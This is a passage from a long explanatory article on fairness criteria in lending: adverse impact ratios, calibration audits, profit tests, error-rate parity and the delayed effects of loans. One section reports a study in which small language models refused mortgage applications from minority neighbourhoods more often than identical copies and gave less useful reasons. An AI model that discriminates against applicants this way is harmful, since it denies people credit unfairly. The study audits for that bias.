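| The 640 best applicants in A, a random 640 in B | 1.000 | 16 points |

A lender with perfect foresight would fail Relman Colfax's threshold, while one that chose its borrowers from B by lottery would get the best possible ratio. The reason is an identity that holds for any lender, where every ratio is B's figure divided by A's:

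adverse impact ratio = ratio of true positive rates × ratio of base rates / ratio of repayment rates among approved loans

For the single 90% cut-off, this is 0.75 × 0.833 / 1 = 0.625. The adverse impact ratio is lower than the ratio of true positive rates when a smaller share of B's applicants would repay. It is higher when B's approved loans default more often, as happens if the lender chooses carelessly. The two measures are equal if both groups have the same base rate and the same repayment rate among approved loans.

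### Looking for a less discriminatory model

When a model fails the firm's test, many of the teams Black and colleagues studied look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models, and Hurlin and colleagues' results support that view. When Hurlin and colleagues removed credit history, loan purpose or savings from the retrained German tree and trained it again, the difference in approval rates between men and women remained significant. The new tree can recover much of the removed information from the remaining variables.

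A few firms search far more widely, training thousands of models with different inputs and settings. They measure each model's disparity and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original. This method uses demographic data only to choose between finished models, which some legal departments find easier to accept than using it in training.

Many firms keep such data away from the people who build their models, for fear of illegally taking race or sex into account. A separate team runs the tests, and the developers may hear only that they have to change the model, not what was wrong with it. One bank gives its developers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can run it so that they can't deduce people's race from the results.

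The biggest arguments are about accuracy. Several companies accept no loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. One participant had met modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful, and called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Others pointed out that the same firms might let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. If firms tolerate that loss in an ageing model, it is hard to see why a much smaller one should rule out a fairer model. The business side makes the final decision and can reject the fair lending team's advice.

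Relman Colfax proposed basing the tolerance on the range of performance expected of the existing model. An alternative that is likely to perform within that range should count as equally good, because a measured AUC, like a measured gap, is subject to chance, and a model's performance also changes over time. On this basis, the firm found an alternative for Upstart that would probably have been workable and had a smaller disparity for black applicants, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete.

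Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's other recommendations but rejected this one, arguing that it would reduce accuracy too much. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records the impasse and warns that lenders may rarely or never adopt an alternative if it has to match the existing model's measured performance exactly.

### Language models that recommend loan decisions

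An auditor who can query a model directly can submit the same application twice with one detail changed. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, did this with four small open language models. They copied 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large black, Hispanic or Asian populations. In each copy, they replaced the neighbourhood's details with those of a nearby, mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level, and left the applicant's finances unchanged.

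Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons. Among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave "other", a reason an applicant can do very little with, for 51.3% of the originals from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of the copies.

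Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

These results probably overstate the problem in practice. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a lender could leave out, and didn't include credit scores, so the models had little else to base their decisions on. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use.

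The paired design avoids one weakness of the adverse impact ratio. Each pair describes the same applicant, so differences in applicants' finances can't explain the gap. But real lenders had refused all of these applications, so nobody knows who would have repaid. Equal opportunity concerns only the applicants who would have repaid, and they could account for most of the New York gap or only a small part of it.

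## Checking whether a score means the same for every group

Calibration is easier to audit than equal opportunity, because the auditor doesn't need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. To check calibration at a score of 90%, an auditor needs repayment records only for people who scored 90%. If the software approves everyone with that score, the lender has a record for each person who took the loan. But the lender has no repayment records for applicants who scored below the cut-off, so the auditor can't check calibration at those scores.

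### The basic check

The auditor sorts the loans into narrow bands by score. For each group within each band, the auditor compares the average predicted repayment rate with the share of borrowers who repaid. The auditor then tests whether any difference between the groups is larger than chance would explain.

In the running example, 90% of borrowers in the 90% band repay in both groups. Suppose instead that only 340 of B's 400 had repaid, or 85%. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be

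√(0.9 × 0.1 / 640 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.021

so the gap would be 5 points, plus or minus 4.2. The auditor could just about conclude that a score of 90% means less in B than in A. With 100 borrowers from B instead of 400, the margin would be 7.4 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

Wide score bands can make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. Suppose a band runs from 80% to 100%, and the average score in it is 92% for A's borrowers and 86% for B's. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the two groups' repayment rates will differ by six points. Comparing each group's repayment rate with its own average score avoids this mistake. If a score has only two values, "low" and "high", the check amounts to comparing the groups' repayment rates on each side of a cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that it then has all the problems of that comparison, including inframarginality.

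### When the score is secret

Lenders often don't disclose their scores, but interest rates can stand in for them. If a lender charges more when it estimates a higher risk, borrowers who pay the same rate should have roughly the same score, and their default rates should match across groups. Coots and colleagues used this method on the online lending platform they audited, and suggest it to regulators because interest rates and defaults are usually easy to obtain. The method works less well if the rate also depends on other things, such as the size of the loan, because borrowers who pay the same rate may have different scores.

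The economist Gary Becker proposed another test, based on profits. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and recovers nothing from defaulters. If it estimates that a borrower has a 10% chance of default, it must charge 20% interest, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. If people like this borrower default 12% of the time, the lender earns only 5.6% (0.88 × 1.20 = 1.056). If they default 8% of the time, it earns 10.4%. An unusually low profit on a group's loans therefore suggests that the lender has underestimated the group's risk and charged it too little.

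Unlike a comparison of default rates, this test doesn't depend on how risk is spread within each group, as long as the lender wants the same return on every loan. If the lender wants a higher return from riskier borrowers, the auditor has to allow for that.

### An audit of a US online lender

Coots and colleagues audited a platform that makes unsecured personal loans. They pooled each group's monthly payments on the 79,251 three-year loans it made in 2019 and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent.

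| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Men paid almost the same interest rate as women but defaulted more often. Black borrowers paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers but also defaulted more often. Men and black borrowers therefore got favourable prices relative to their actual risk.

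The lender's attitude to risk doesn't explain this. The lender aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so it would accept lower returns from black borrowers and men only if their loans were safer. But these groups were among the riskiest, both by the lender's own targets and by the share of the money it lost. Accurate pricing should have made their loans slightly more profitable than average.

Another possibility is that black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. Coots and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for, and found similar gaps. The estimates required some extrapolation because they were based on people who had actually borrowed.

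The remaining explanation is a miscalibrated score. The lender wouldn't share its score, but it did share the input data, which Coots and colleagues used to train their own model. Like the lender's, this model didn't use race or gender. Its predictions were accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated how often black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Consistent with this, the interest rate check found that at any given rate, black borrowers defaulted more than white borrowers, and women defaulted less than men.

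When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to the model, its predictions became accurate for every group. They estimate that using this second model would change approvals and prices as follows:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
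| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

US law doesn't allow a lender to use race or gender in this way. The correction would also probably harm equal opportunity for black applicants, by reducing the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, while improving it for women. Coots and colleagues didn't estimate true positive rates, but a lender that approves fewer black applicants overall is unlikely to approve more of those who would repay.

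A lender that checks only its model's overall accuracy would probably miss the problem. Adding race and gender to the model raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. A model can have a high AUC because it ranks people well, even if its estimates for a whole group are a few points too high or too low.

The audit covers only one lender and relies on estimates of race and gender, which may understate the racial gaps. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they assigned each borrower to the single most likely group. The rebuilt model is a more serious weakness, because the lender's own score may have different errors. The interest rate check reduces this concern, since the lender's real score was used to set those rates.

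The profit test also covers only prices, so it can miss discrimination in approvals. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random and still pass the test by offering fair terms to the rest.

### Testing approvals at the margin

To test approvals, an auditor needs to know how often people who only just got a loan default. If those from one group default less often, the lender has probably held that group to a higher standard. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) identifies such people among applicants for US mortgages. Regulators periodically examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people whom the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate for these borrowers is 30%.

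The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, too close to suggest that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard. Yet the banks approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants.

### What earlier studies found

Coots and colleagues' results for race match the best evidence on American credit scores generally. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They studied VantageScore 4.0, a competitor of FICO that uses the same range. Among people with a score of 650, these shares fell at least 90 days behind on a debt or bill in the next four years:

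| Group | Share who fell seriously behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

The score was miscalibrated by class too. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth fell seriously behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth. The racial gap was largest among people in their early to mid-twenties, who have had little time to build a credit history, and it did not close at older ages.

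These figures cover existing debts and bills, many of them for phones and utilities, rather than new loans. A lender may also use other information to correct the score's errors.

The Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion about race in 2007, using about 200,000 credit reports from 2003. But in 2022, VantageScore's own study, which inferred race from ZIP codes, found no racial bias in the score that Bakker and colleagues examined. When Bakker and colleagues inferred race the same way in their data, most of the gap disappeared, so they concluded that the ZIP codes were the main reason for the disagreement. Like weighting by neighbourhood, inferring race from ZIP codes can hide a gap between groups because each area contains people from both.

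There is less evidence about gender. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang studied subprime borrowing, which serves people with weak credit records, and found that scores were biased against women. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes their result as women receiving lower scores than men with the same risk. Bakker and colleagues found that men and women have nearly identical average scores. Both findings can be true, because similar average scores would still overstate women's risk if women default less often than men.

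Whether a score looks biased against black people depends on the test. Black people default more often than white people with the same score, so the score is too generous to them by the standard of calibration. But among people who avoided serious delinquency over the four years, black people started with an average score 75 points lower than that of white people. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score also used race, the gap between the average black and white scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130. Calibrating the score would therefore make it harder for many black people who repay their debts to get a loan.

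### How noise can look like bias

A score can be miscalibrated without favouring anyone. Suppose that true creditworthiness is on the same scale as the score, and that it averages 700 in one group and 600 in another. Each person's score is their true creditworthiness plus a random error, which is zero on average in both groups. The best estimate of someone's true creditworthiness is then a weighted average:

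(h₁ × score + h₀ × group average) / (h₁ + h₀)

Here h₁ is 1 divided by the variance of the error, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. If the two variances are equal, the best estimate is halfway between the score and the group average. For someone who scores 650, that is 675 in the first group and 625 in the second. The same score means a higher risk in the second group, although the errors don't favour either group. If the error variance is three times as large for the second group, the estimate for that group falls to 612.5.

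Blattner and Nelson make this argument about mortgage applicants. They found that people with the same score defaulted at different rates depending on their group, and their simulations produced the same pattern from noise alone. However, Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the study as finding no miscalibration among mortgage applicants. Noise would also explain why Coots and colleagues' model underestimated the risk of black borrowers, who default more than average, and overestimated that of women, who default less.

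If noise is the cause, better data should reduce the miscalibration, but it isn't clear which data would work. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a crisis, which credit files don't record. Income data might help, but Bakker and colleagues find that income and wealth together explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in delinquency between groups.

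### Calibrated but less informative

A calibrated score can still contain less information about one group than another. Suppose a random quarter of group A's applicants have credit files too thin to tell them apart, so the lender scores them all at the group's base rate of 72%. The score is still calibrated, but the lender refuses all of them because 72% is below its break-even rate. It now approves 432 of A's 720 would-be repayers instead of 576, so the true positive rate drops from 80% to 60%. The AUC falls only from 0.81 to 0.78.

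Real differences in AUC can be larger than this. Blattner and Nelson examined an earlier VantageScore for people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They measured default on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, so that they could include applicants whom mortgage lenders had refused. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A lender that chose cut-offs to approve the same share of would-be defaulters in each group would therefore generally approve a smaller share of would-be repayers in the disadvantaged groups.

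One possible cause is that a model trained mostly on other people fits these groups badly. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from 364,979 applications, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, made almost no difference to the gap in accuracy.

The data mattered much more. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on record, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Differences like these explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest came from people with no past defaults, perhaps because minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default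 harder to predict.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated that if the score were as precise for minority applicants as for others, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from lenders refusing fewer people whose true risk was low enough for a loan. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because a more precise score would also lead lenders to refuse some high-risk applicants they now approve.

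These estimates depend on a model in which risks and errors follow normal distributions and competition keeps lenders' profits at zero. They also describe an improvement in information that nobody yet knows how to achieve.

### What better models change

A more accurate model can raise or lower a group's true positive rate. Suppose a new model splits B's 60% band into 100 people who repay 85% of the time and 100 who repay 35% of the time. The lender now approves the first 100, and B's true positive rate rises from 60% to 74%. If the model instead splits the 90% band into 300 people who repay 95% of the time and 100 who repay 75% of the time, the lender refuses the 100 who repay 75% of the time, and the rate falls from 60% to 47.5%. In both cases, the scores remain calibrated and the lender earns more.

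*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways better technology can affect groups differently. One is flexibility. A traditional model might assume that each extra debt adds the same amount of risk, while a machine learning model can learn that it adds much more for people with low incomes. The other is triangulation, in which the model combines permitted facts to infer a characteristic it isn't allowed to use, such as race.

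Triangulation doesn't seem to have mattered much in Blattner and Nelson's data. Their machine learning models were better than a simple one at inferring who belonged to a minority, yet the gap in accuracy between groups was similar for both kinds of model. This result is weak evidence about calibration, though, because a model that can infer race can correct its estimates for a whole group without ranking people any better.

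Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Goldsmith-Pinkham reports that black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Fuster and colleagues found that approvals would probably rise in every group, but that average interest rates could also rise for black and Hispanic borrowers. An audit of true positive rates alone might therefore show an improvement for these borrowers even if they were paying more for their loans.

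## Choosing between the criteria

The online lender that underestimated how often black borrowers would default could in principle have corrected its score, which would have led it to approve fewer black applicants. Someone who equates fairness with calibration should welcome that correction, while someone who equates it with equal opportunity should probably oppose it. The impossibility theorems can't resolve this disagreement, because they only establish which criteria can be satisfied at the same time.

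### The case for equal error rates

With a single 90% cut-off, the lender in the running example turns away 240 people in group B who would have repaid. Being right on average about people with similar files doesn't help those it wrongly refuses. Equal error rates rest on the idea that people who behave the same way should, on balance, be treated the same whatever their group. If the lender refuses 40% of B's repayers and 20% of A's, B bears more than its share of the mistakes.

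One reply is that the complaint belongs to each refused person, not to the group. The lender also refuses 144 applicants in A who would have repaid, and they have the same complaint. Anyone who objects to refusing creditworthy people should want fewer such refusals in total. Equal opportunity doesn't guarantee that, because a lender can satisfy it by refusing more applicants in A who would have repaid.

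Another reply concerns risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, judges the fairness of a decision process by how it exposes people to the risk of a harmful mistake. The lender doesn't know in advance who will repay, and on the information it has, an applicant with a score of 60% runs the same risk in either group. A defender of equal error rates can answer that the lender's information is part of the problem. Good borrowers in group B may have low scores because the lender has collected little information that would distinguish them from bad ones.

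Kozodoi and colleagues instead start from how each mistake harms the applicant. An applicant who would have repaid but is refused misses a chance to improve their position. A borrower who can't repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow later, which can be worse. They therefore favour equalized odds, which limits group differences in the rates of both mistakes. They say it would be the wrong criterion where one outcome is always better for the applicant, as in college admissions. They reject demographic parity because it can leave the group that defaults more often with more debt it can't repay. They object to equal repayment rates among approved loans because these can coexist with very different chances of approval for good borrowers.

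This argument supports equalized odds more strongly than equal opportunity. When the lender lowers B's cut-off to 60% to satisfy equal opportunity, the share of B's would-be defaulters who get a loan rises from 10% to 30%. By Kozodoi and colleagues' reasoning, the additional loans harm the would-be defaulters who receive them. Their objection to demographic parity also applies in part to equalized odds. If 30% of would-be defaulters in each group get a loan, 12% of B's applicants and 8.4% of A's will borrow and default, because a larger share of B's applicants would default.

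Equalized odds also costs the lender more. On FICO data with an 82% break-even rate, Hardt and colleagues calculated the share of the maximum possible profit that a lender would keep under each policy:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Protecting would-be defaulters as well as repayers therefore raises the sacrifice from about 7% of profit to about 20%.

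### The case for calibration and one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a practice they describe as long-standing, in which the lender estimates each person's risk as accurately as it can, decides how much risk is acceptable, and applies that limit to everyone. They defend it because it treats equal risks equally, and they regard the calibration of the resulting scores as "largely incidental". They also argue that, with a well-chosen limit, the policy maximizes a natural measure of welfare in every group.

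They connect this to Gary Becker's idea of taste-based discrimination, in which someone gives up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment from one group but accepts 80% from another acts as if it had such a taste, whatever its motive. Error rates are a poor guide to whether a lender is doing this, because they also vary with the mix of risks in each group.

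Applying the same limit to everyone may require a lender to consider group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of Wisconsin, which uses separate tools to predict reoffending by men and women. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a single tool would overstate women's risk. Long argues more generally that a miscalibrated score has the same effect as the wrong cut-off. If a lender's scores overstate repayment in B by ten points, its 80% cut-off leads it to lend to people in B with a 70% chance of repaying, but not to people in A with the same chance.

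In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) goes further and argues that no statistical criterion, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. Hedden imagines two rooms of 100 people, where each person holds a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. In the first room, 50 coins have a 90% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. In the second, 50 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

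On average, 50 coins land heads in each room. The algorithm correctly predicts 45 of them in the first room and 30 in the second, so its true positive rates are 90% and 60%. Its false positive rates are 10% and 40%. Yet it makes the best possible prediction for every coin, and its predictions don't depend on which room the coin is in. If this algorithm is fair, equal error rates aren't necessary for fairness, even when base rates are equal.

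*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. The number on a coin describes that coin, but a lender has no such number for an applicant and has to estimate one from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for loans.

The reply exposes a gap in the argument. If the algorithm could read the labels in the first room but knew only the average for the second, it would give everyone in the second room a score of 50% and predict heads for none of them. Those scores would be calibrated, but the holders of the 60% coins would have good reason to complain. Hedden's example leaves this case out because the algorithm knows everything there is to know about each coin. Hedden also limits the thesis to predictions, and accepts that people can use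 a fair prediction unfairly. A lender still has to decide where to set its cut-off and whether to use the same one for everyone.

Other philosophers doubt that calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that miscalibration is discriminatory in some uses and harmless in others. In lending, for example, an error that raises B's scores from 92% to 97% changes no decision at an 80% cut-off, but it would change the price if the lender charged by risk.

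A weaker requirement than calibration might also be enough. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds in more than trivial cases. Whether a lender should accept it depends on whether it preserves what the lender valued in calibration. It probably doesn't if the lender wants a score of 80% to mean the same thing in both groups.

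### Error rates as evidence

Unequal error rates could still be a reason for suspicion, as Hedden allows. He cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who compares groups by the ratio between their false positive and false negative rates. This ratio reflects how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, but doesn't claim that fairness requires the ratios to match.

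In the running example, the 90% cut-off approves 22.9% of would-be defaulters in A and refuses 20% of would-be repayers, so the ratio of the two error rates is 1.14. In B, the rates are 10% and 40%, a ratio of 0.25. The lender seems to be lenient with A and cautious with B.

The lender does neither deliberately, since the ratios differ only because more of A's applicants have high scores. Hellman's measure is therefore useful as a reason to investigate but weak as proof. Different ratios would be much stronger evidence if the two groups had the same distribution of risk, because differences in risk could not then explain them. An investigator who finds different ratios should ask whether the lender uses different standards, and then whether it could have learned more about B.

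### Calibrated scores that leave out useful information

The second question matters because a lender can keep its score calibrated while ignoring facts that would identify good borrowers. For example, one group might include 200 applicants with little credit history. Half have paid their rent on time for years, and 95% of that half would repay a loan, while 45% of the other half would.

| | Score | Decision at an 80% cut-off | Would-be repayers |
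|---|---|---|---|
| Lender ignores rent: all 200 | 70% | Refuse | 140 |
| Lender uses rent: 100 who paid on time | 95% | Approve | 95 |
| Lender uses rent: the other 100 | 45% | Refuse | 45 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated, so either lender would pass a calibration audit. But their true positive rates differ, because the lender that ignores rent approves none of the 140 repayers and the one that uses it approves 95 of them, or 68%.

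The usual defence, that competition discourages this sort of carelessness, applies only when the missing data is worth more to the lender than it costs. Here the rent records would be worth 75, because the lender could make 100 loans that earn 0.75 each on average. A lender that could get the records for less would forgo profit by leaving them out. But if they cost 100, a purely commercial lender would not buy them, and the 95 good borrowers would go without loans for a reason unrelated to prejudice.

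Long therefore treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure, since a calibrated lender can still be "unjustifiably inaccurate". *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this emphasis on accuracy. It measures how far a classifier departs from applying one threshold to everyone's true risk, and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less. Neither work establishes how much a lender must spend on accuracy before the remaining errors become excusable. Equal opportunity gives the lender some incentive to spend more. However, in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) cite a study by Fu and colleagues in which a requirement of equal impact weakened firms' incentive to improve their models and could leave everyone worse off.

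### What both criteria take as given

Calibration and equal opportunity both depend on recorded repayment, so a lender that records defaults more leniently for one group can distort both criteria. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. Their example is arrest data, since police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences.

Even accurate records reflect existing inequality. If B's members have less wealth because of past discrimination, fewer of them can lose a job without missing payments. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay in those circumstances, and calibration requires scores to match the repayment rates that result. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy both criteria and leave the wealth gap unchanged.

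Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off for all groups may be the wrong policy when a decision has large effects beyond the loan. They mention that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. But a loan someone can't repay makes them poorer, so whether easier credit would narrow or widen the wealth gap depends on what happens to the people who get the extra loans.

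### How a loan changes the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of those effects. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by g points, and defaulting lowers it by d points. A refusal leaves the score unchanged. For someone with repayment probability p, the expected effect of a loan is

p × g − (1 − p) × d

The model adds up this effect for everyone the lender approves and divides by the size of the group to get the change in the group's average score. Liu and colleagues call a rise improvement, no change stagnation, and a fall active harm. They call it relative harm when a fairness criterion leaves the group with a lower average score than pure profit-seeking would have.

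The formula has the same form as the one for the lender's profit, so borrowers also have a break-even repayment rate, equal to d / (g + d). If repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, this rate is 66.7%. The lender's break-even rate in the running example is 80%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, although the lender would lose. At 60%, both would lose. Extra lending therefore raises a group's average score as long as the extra borrowers' chances of repaying fall between the two break-even rates.

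The running example can produce every outcome. In the table, a repaid loan adds 75 points, and the number of points a default subtracts varies. The profit-seeking lender approves B's 90% band. Equal opportunity adds the 60% band. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve 64% of B, the same share as A, so it also adds 40 people from the 30% band.

| Points lost after a default | B's average change: profit only | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
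|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +24 | +27 | +25.8 |
| 150 | +21 | +18 | +14.7 |
| 300 | +15 | 0 | −7.5 |

With the smallest penalty, equal opportunity and demographic parity both raise group B's average score more than profit-seeking does. With the middle penalty, they still raise it, but by less than profit-seeking does. With the largest, equal opportunity leaves the average unchanged and demographic parity lowers it.

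In the table, the lender complies by lending more to B. It could instead lend less to A, which costs 80 rather than 200 when the groups are equally large. If A is more than two and a half times as large as B, cutting A's loans costs more than expanding B's, so the lender lends more to B. This is why Liu and colleagues find that a small minority is most exposed to excessive lending under both criteria.

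They also prove, more generally, that profit-seeking never lowers a group's average score if the lender's break-even rate is higher than the borrowers'. They consider this assumption mild because a lender risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. If two groups' scores have the same spread around different averages, demographic parity can do active harm in cases where equal opportunity doesn't, because equal opportunity expands lending less.

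Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose group C, whose applicants score either 90% or 15%, and the version of A in which a quarter of applicants have thin files each have 1,000 applicants. The lender approves 40% of C and 48% of A, but the true positive rate is 80% in C and 60% in A. The cheapest way to equalize the true positive rates is to refuse 100 of C's best applicants, which costs the lender 50. Approving 200 applicants with thin files in A would also equalize the rates, but would cost 80.

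### The simulation on FICO data

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing white and black borrowers. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking changed that average by about the same amount, and neither lowered it.

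When a default cost the lender ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm. The difference comes from the gap between the lender's break-even repayment rate and the borrower's, which is 66.7%. At a ratio of four, the lender already approves people with an 80% chance of repaying, so it can't lower its cutoff much before it includes people below 66.7%. At a ratio of ten, the cutoff is 91%, which excludes many people who would gain from a loan.

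The result is more a warning about demographic parity than a forecast. Liu and colleagues chose the two score changes themselves, and the running example shows how much the result depends on them. The data also count default on any debt, so they understate repayment on new loans. Higher repayment rates would put more applicants above the borrowers' break-even rate, which would make extra lending look better.

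The choice of criterion also depends on errors in the lender's score. Liu and colleagues show that fairness criteria are more likely to help a disadvantaged group if the lender underestimates how well its members repay, since the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse are safer than they look. Evidence from the online platform suggests this applies to women, whose risk the rebuilt model slightly overestimated. The model appeared to underestimate the risk of black borrowers, so extra loans to them based on the uncorrected score would be riskier than they seemed.

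Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly at the outcome by choosing the cut-off that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. With a 75-point penalty, a lender willing to give up 200 in profit would approve B's 60% band and stop there. With a 150-point penalty, it would keep the 90% cut-off even if it could afford to lose profit. This avoids lending to people whom a loan would probably hurt, but the lender needs a reliable estimate of how loans change people's lives, and a credit score is only a rough measure of that.

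### Repeated lending

One round of loans may not be enough to judge a policy. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, a 2019 study, simulated groups over many rounds using credit data. Equal opportunity and demographic parity each led both groups to a good long-run position, but demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group first. According to the study, the best policy depends on the task and on where the groups start.

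A generous cut-off might benefit the lender later. Suppose someone with a 79% chance of repaying gets a loan on which the lender expects to lose 0.05. If they repay, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, and that loan earns 0.5 on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time. The lender therefore expects to gain about 0.35 over the two loans. It would expect an overall loss on someone who starts at 60%, because it expects to lose 1 on the first loan and earn only 0.3 on the second.

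Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study this effect with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the FICO data. A default again lowers an applicant's score by 150 points, but a refusal now lowers it by 50. They compare lenders that put different weights on reducing refusals in the worse-off group. They find that if repayment adds 75 points, a lender could lower the cut-off for black applicants from about 655 to about 580, without changing the cut-off for white applicants, and do at least as well in the next round. If repayment adds 150 points, the cut-off for black applicants could fall to about 550.

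The benefit disappeared when the lender tried to equalize refusal rates instead of reducing them for the worse-off group. In that case, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants, who were 88% of the total, and lost more on them than it gained on black applicants. The comparison also covers only the round after the scores change, so it leaves out the lender's loss on the first round of extra loans. That loss is small near the break-even rate but could be large at a score of 580.

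Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a fairness measure can mislead when tracked over time. If refusals damage people's creditworthiness more than defaults do, a lender can reduce its count of wrongly refused repayers by refusing more people, because some of them become unable to repay and no longer count as mistakes. Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. In one simulation, in which scores could only fall, extra loans made black applicants less creditworthy, and accuracy improved because more of the later refusals counted as correct.

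### The effort of getting approved next time

Fang and colleagues ask how much a refused applicant would have to change before applying again. They define effort as the smallest weighted change that would lift the applicant over the cut-off. Some changes, such as becoming younger, are impossible, and the weights reflect how hard the others are. Effort parity holds when the average effort of refused applicants is the same in each group.

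The calculation is simple for a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up points on the log-odds scale. If income is the only thing an applicant can change, and each extra $10,000 adds 0.1 to the log-odds, someone who falls short by 0.4 needs another $40,000. With several features, the easiest route spreads the change across them. A second version accounts for indirect effects, such as a higher income lowering the debt-to-income ratio, and counts only the changes the applicant makes directly.

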